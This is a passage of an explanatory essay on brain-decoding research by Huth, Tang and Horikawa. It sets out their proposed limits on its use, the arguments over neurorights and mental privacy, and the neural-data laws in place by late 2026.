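Sankaran and Chiong do not want to ban semantic decoding. Some strokes, some forms of ALS and some dementias damage the motor areas themselves, and people with that damage may need a decoder that uses signals from earlier stages of speech production. They also acknowledge recent evidence that inner speech can be decoded from the motor cortex, which makes the line between motor and semantic decoding less clear. They ask researchers to test whether a decoder trained on deliberate communication also works on signals produced without that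 intent. Semantic decoding is more open to misuse, but they note that it is at a much earlier stage of development and is less accurate than motor decoding.

### Whether to look for stray thoughts

Such tests lead back to the question Huth asked Nita Farahany, whether he should try to decode stray thoughts. She advised him to go ahead so that others could design safeguards, but he was uneasy. He told Pinkerton that it was "a little weird" to feel a responsibility to do things that are "creepier". Although he ended with "I don't know", the argument that seemed to matter to him was that his lab could find the limits and discuss them in public, "instead of somebody just going and doing it and hiding it away".

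Huth's hesitation is understandable, because the experiment would come close to decoding people who are resting and not doing any task, which he and Tang had decided should be off limits. Farahany's argument is strong where the result would be a warning, as it was with cross-participant decoding. It is weaker if the experiment has to produce a working method to show that one exists, since other people could then use it.

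Other researchers have come closer to decoding private thought. Tomoyasu Horikawa, a neuroscientist at the Japanese company NTT, scanned six people while they watched short videos and while they recalled them. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) trained a program to predict a numerical summary of each video's caption from the scans, then searched for a sentence whose summary was closest to the prediction. When people were watching the videos, the generated text identified the right video among 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. The method also produced descriptions of recalled videos, and it worked on watched videos even without signals from the brain's main language regions. A silent verbal task such as listing animals might therefore disrupt it less than it disrupted Huth and Tang's decoder, but that would need to be tested.

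In Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity—And Writes Captions for It*, Huth said, "It's surprising you can get that much detail." He also warned that others could in theory use revealed thoughts, emotions and health conditions for surveillance, manipulation or discrimination. He and Horikawa agreed that neither of their systems had crossed a line, partly because both require the participants' consent. To work, though, the systems need participants' cooperation rather than their consent, and people can also cooperate because of a threat.

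Horikawa's procedure shows that decoding stray thoughts is still a long way off. His participants deliberately recalled particular videos, and he averaged five recordings of each recollection to get a cleaner signal. A passing thought about lunch comes once and unpredictably, so there would be no repeat recordings to average. Horikawa says on the project's website that dreams and mind-wandering would need further testing.

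## The rules Huth and Tang ask for, and the disputes about them

When the decoder began to work, Huth and Tang read widely about the ethics of brain decoding and decided that some uses should be off limits. The fullest list of those uses is a journalist's summary of both men's conclusions in Scientific American, so its exact wording shouldn't carry much weight. In their own public statements, Tang has mostly asked for policies, while Huth has mostly explained why it makes sense to act early.

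### What they would forbid

The summary rules out decoding people without their knowledge, and decoding people at rest, when they are not doing a task. It gives no separate reason for the second ban, but the reason is probably that someone lying idle in a scanner has only private thoughts to decode, while someone listening to a story or imagining one has chosen what to attend to. Tang told MIT Technology Review that "nobody's brain should be decoded without their cooperation". People can cooperate without consenting, but Tang also told Airhart that people should use these devices only "when they want to".

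Huth and Tang also want to keep decoding out of the legal system and any other setting where its errors could have real consequences. Their decoder confuses who did what, so it could make a witness look like the culprit. Police may use such tools before they are accurate. Pinkerton reports that police in Singapore and investigators in India have already used EEG tests meant to show whether a suspect recognises details of a crime, despite many objections that the data are too unreliable to support a conviction.

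Taken literally, that rule would also exclude much of medicine, because misreading a paralysed patient's answer about treatment could do great harm. Another of their rules seems designed to deal with this. It says people should use a decoder only where the user can verify the output. For example, carers could ask yes-or-no questions to confirm a decoded sentence with someone who has locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed. The patient could then reject a wrong sentence. A suspect could reject every incriminating sentence in the same way, so the rule would make a decoder nearly useless for interrogation.

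Verification may get harder as AI supplies more of each sentence, because a tired patient might accept a fluent sentence that is only roughly right. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, raised a similar worry in Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* He asked whether users who hand some control to an AI would find its actions alien or come to feel that they had wanted them all along.

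The summary says employers should not use employees' brain data without consent. Employers already collect such data. In 2018 the *South China Morning Post* reported that dozens of Chinese factories and businesses were using devices to monitor workers' emotions. A brain scientist told the newspaper that the workers resisted at first but then "got used to the device". The rule as summarised would still let employers ask for consent, which offers little protection to workers who could lose their jobs by refusing.

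Finally, Huth and Tang ask companies to be open about how they intend to use brain data from consumer devices. A decoder that needs no surgery is not subject to the strict oversight that applies to medical implants, so buyers depend heavily on what the seller tells them.

Tang wants governments to act while the technology is immature. He told Airhart that people should have a right to their thoughts and their brain data. According to Quartz, he also told BBC Science Focus that it was very important "to regulate what brain data can and cannot be used for". These protections differ because a right over data applies wherever the recording goes, while a limit on uses would forbid some purposes regardless of who holds the recording. Huth argues for acting early on the grounds that nobody knows how good the technology will be in five or ten years, and that some reasonable possibilities are "dystopian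 enough" to start thinking about now.

### A recording that someone can decode again

Tang's most distinctive argument is that decoders may recover more from stored brain scans as the programs improve. In an April 2023 article on Medium, which Scientific American quotes, he wrote that what a decoder could recover from a scan in a year's time "may be very different from what can be decoded today".

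Tang's early decoding of the driver's licence story was an example of this. He adjusted the program at home for weeks and ran it on recordings the laboratory had already made, so nobody had to go back into the scanner. Other researchers have since built a different decoder using recordings made in Huth's laboratory of people listening to stories.

Those people had volunteered for research on language, but someone who buys an EEG headband to track their concentration has agreed to much less. If the manufacturer keeps the raw recordings, a later program might find signs of depression in them, and the buyer could not take back any recordings the company had already sold. Cathy Kipp, the legislator who sponsored Colorado's neural data bill, made the same argument to KFF Health News, asking about data collected today, "what can you read from it five years from now".

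No program can recover information that the sensor never picked up, and a cheap headband records far less than an fMRI scanner. But researchers don't know how much even a crude recording contains, so a company cannot tell its customers what they are giving away. Openness is therefore a weaker remedy than it sounds, because a company could describe its plans honestly and still hold data that later reveals something it never planned to look for. Tang also asked companies to protect brain data carefully, and his argument seems to imply that they should keep less of it and delete it sooner.

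Few companies promised anything like that in 2024. Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024), in *Safeguarding Brain Data*, examined the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to the public. They found that 29 appeared to have no meaningful limits on their access to customers' neural data. Only 13 mentioned neural data explicitly, 14 gave customers an explicit right to delete their data, and four mentioned trying to collect less data.

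The evidence on selling data is weaker than some accounts suggest. Two companies implied that they sold data, four said that they did not, and the other 24 did not explicitly mention it. Yet Yuste (2025), in *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns*, writes that most of the companies allowed the sale of data to third parties. This counts companies that didn't mention sales as allowing them. Their silence may well leave them free to sell data, but it doesn't show that they have claimed the right to do so or used it. All three authors have roles with the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for neural data laws, or with its lawyers. They state that they studied documents and make no claims about the companies' intentions.

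A company can later change a good privacy policy. Nita Farahany told The Record that Meta keeps the data from its neural wristband on the device for now, but that this term of service "could quickly change".

### Why they carry on

Huth told Ramakrishnan (2023), in *A 'brain decoder' can read minds. But how good is it?*, that the main goal was to help people who cannot talk after a stroke or another medical emergency. He and Tang believe the benefits outweigh the risks if the right guardrails are in place.

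In his interview with Pinkerton, Huth compared brain decoding to "computers themselves", which people have used for surveillance but also for a great deal of good. He said that it did not fit the "nuclear bomb mold", and Pinkerton spelled out the contrast by describing the bomb as a tool that is pretty much only good for killing people. The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the research has no legitimate use, but it is less reassuring about the harms. Companies built surveillance into everyday computing long before most governments regulated it, so if decoding really is like computing, the case for early rules is stronger.

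*Promises but Also Perils*, a commentary from October 2026, argues that the clinical purpose of research cannot determine how others later use the tools it produces. In Huth and Tang's own work, for example, the silent films that spare patients hours of training also let a laboratory build a language decoder from film data.

Huth and Tang may also have a financial interest. UT Austin disclosed in 2023 that the two had filed a patent application related to the decoder under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets inventors seek protection in many countries through one filing. A patent holder can refuse to license an invention for uses such as interrogation, but the university did not mention any plan to do so in its announcement.

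### Whether the threat calls for new rights

Edmund Lalor, a neuroscientist at the University of Rochester, thought the decoder posed minimal threat to privacy. He told Ramakrishnan in June 2023 that researchers were "very, very far away" from quickly reading anyone's mind without their knowledge. He pointed out that the subjects had knowingly spent many hours in a scanner for quite imperfect results.

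Huth and Tang said much the same about the 2023 system, so the disagreement is over how reassuring that is. The many hours of scanning it required have since fallen to about one for a new person, which weakens part of Lalor's argument. The rest still holds, because a person would notice being put in an fMRI scanner. But employers and police can openly misuse even an inaccurate device.

Yuste thinks the danger calls for new human rights. In 2017 he helped convene the Morningside Group, about 25 experts whose *Nature* article was among the works Huth and Tang read. He later set out five "neurorights": mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental enhancement, and protection from biased algorithms. Huth and Tang's list falls almost entirely under the first. Yuste fears that a loss of mental privacy "could be irreversible", and he wants an international treaty with its own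 agency, similar to the arrangement for atomic energy. Jared Genser, who co-founded the Neurorights Foundation with him, thinks a new treaty is unnecessary because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already protects privacy. Genser argues that if the bodies overseeing the covenant interpreted that right to include mental privacy, more than 170 countries would have to bring their laws into line.

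Daniel Susser and Laura Cabrera doubt that brain data poses a special problem. In Scientific American's *New Neurotechnology Is Blurring the Lines around Mental Privacy*, Cabrera explains their view that the risks resemble those of ordinary online surveillance. Brain activity is hard to interpret without other evidence, since the same surge might mean fear or excitement, while a browser history can already reveal very sensitive information. Cabrera suggests that strengthening existing privacy laws may do more good than focusing on new technology.

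For most people today this seems right, because companies have years of their browsing history but no scans of their brains. The semantic decoder complicates the argument, though, because Huth and Tang used it to recover from brain recordings some of the meaning of a story that someone silently imagined, which leaves no trace in a browser.

Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, distinguishes a narrow sense of mental privacy from a broad one. The narrow sense concerns decoding what a person is thinking, feeling or perceiving at a given moment, as the semantic decoder tries to do. The broad sense concerns statistical inferences about a person's traits, states or risks. An EEG recording might indicate a risk of depression, for example, without revealing what the person is thinking. Susser and Cabrera's comparison with online surveillance fits the broad sense much better.

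Ienca argues that decoding thoughts and making inferences need different rules. For decoding, he proposes informed consent tied to a particular purpose. For inferences, he wants data used only for the purpose for which it was collected, and a review of whether each inference is necessary and proportionate. He doubts that a single framework of neurorights can cover both.

Huth and Tang's rules suit decoded thoughts better than predictions of disease. A patient can reject a decoded sentence they didn't mean, but cannot check a prediction that they will develop dementia. The proposed ban on decoding people at rest would also miss researchers' use of resting scans to estimate disease risk, which involves no decoding of thoughts. Their demands about employers and consumer companies cover both uses because they apply to brain data in general.

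### What the law covered in late 2026

No law met all of their demands.

| Demand | Closest rule in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No decoding without the person's knowledge or at rest | Chile's constitutional amendment; privacy laws in five US states | The state laws regulate data and not the act of decoding |
| No use in courts or where errors do harm | Possibly Chile's amendment | The US neural data laws have no such ban |
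| Use only where the person can verify the output | None of the laws discussed here | No requirement to let the person check |
| No use of employees' brain data without consent | California's AB 1883, signed in September 2026 | One state, with exceptions for safety and some defence work |
| Openness from companies about consumer brain data | State privacy laws | Companies cannot disclose what data may reveal later |
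| Protection while the technology is immature | Chile in 2021; five US states since 2024 | No comprehensive US federal privacy law |

Chile went furthest in principle when its congress voted unanimously in 2021 to protect mental privacy in the constitution, after a campaign by the senator Guido Girardi with Yuste as technical adviser. Girardi then sued Emotiv, which makes an EEG headset, and in 2023 the Supreme Court found that the company had violated the new protection. The ruling shows that the amendment can be enforced against a consumer company, but it did not concern decoded language, interrogation or evidence in court. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul has also amended its constitution to protect brain data, according to Yuste.

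US states have mostly extended existing privacy laws, the approach Cabrera prefers. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* lists Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's legislature had passed a bill, but the governor had not signed it when the article appeared. Yuste calls this approach "fast and effective" and credits the Neurorights Foundation with part of the progress.

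California made such a change with SB 1223, which classes neural data as sensitive personal information, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). Consumers can tell a business to use the data only as reasonably necessary to provide what they asked for. The buyer of a concentration headband, for example, could object to the company searching old recordings for signs of illness. This partly addresses Tang's worry about stored data, but only if buyers know about the right and use it.

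What the laws cover also depends on how they define neural data. California's definition includes measurements of the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nerves elsewhere in the body, but excludes anything inferred from other sources. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, objects that many definitions leave out the peripheral nerves, so they could exclude a wristband that picks up nerve signals. He considers neural data laws necessary but "far from sufficient", because companies can learn so much about people's minds from other data. Ienca and Farahany also worry that laws focused on raw recordings miss the inferences companies draw by combining those recordings with other information. Farahany and her colleagues have proposed giving developers a legal duty to act in their users' best interests, like the duty a doctor owes a patient.

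In one respect, California's law on workplace surveillance goes further than Huth and Tang asked. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data, with no exception for workers who consent, so it also protects workers who are not in a position to refuse. But it still lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", which might cover a headset that detects tired drivers, and the maximum penalty is $500 for each violation. The governor signed the law on 30 September 2026. California laws generally take effect the following January, so it was probably not in force at the end of the year.

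In *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, Antonopoulos explained in November 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive use of neural data, but only case by case. This power gives some support to the demand for openness, because a company that broke its own promises about brain data would be an obvious target. Three senators introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make the commission review how the law should protect such data, but the review would not itself forbid any of the uses on Huth and Tang's list.

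UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, has issued guidelines on neurotechnology, and so has the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. A UNESCO recommendation does not bind governments, so it can support Huth and Tang's demands but gives no one the right to enforce them.

The largest gap concerns the state's use of decoders, even though forced interrogation was among Huth's first fears. US consumer privacy laws govern businesses, so they would not stop a police force from using a decoder. Ordinary rules on scientific evidence might keep decoded text out of an American courtroom, but judges apply those rules case by case, and an interrogation can harm someone even if it never leads to a trial.
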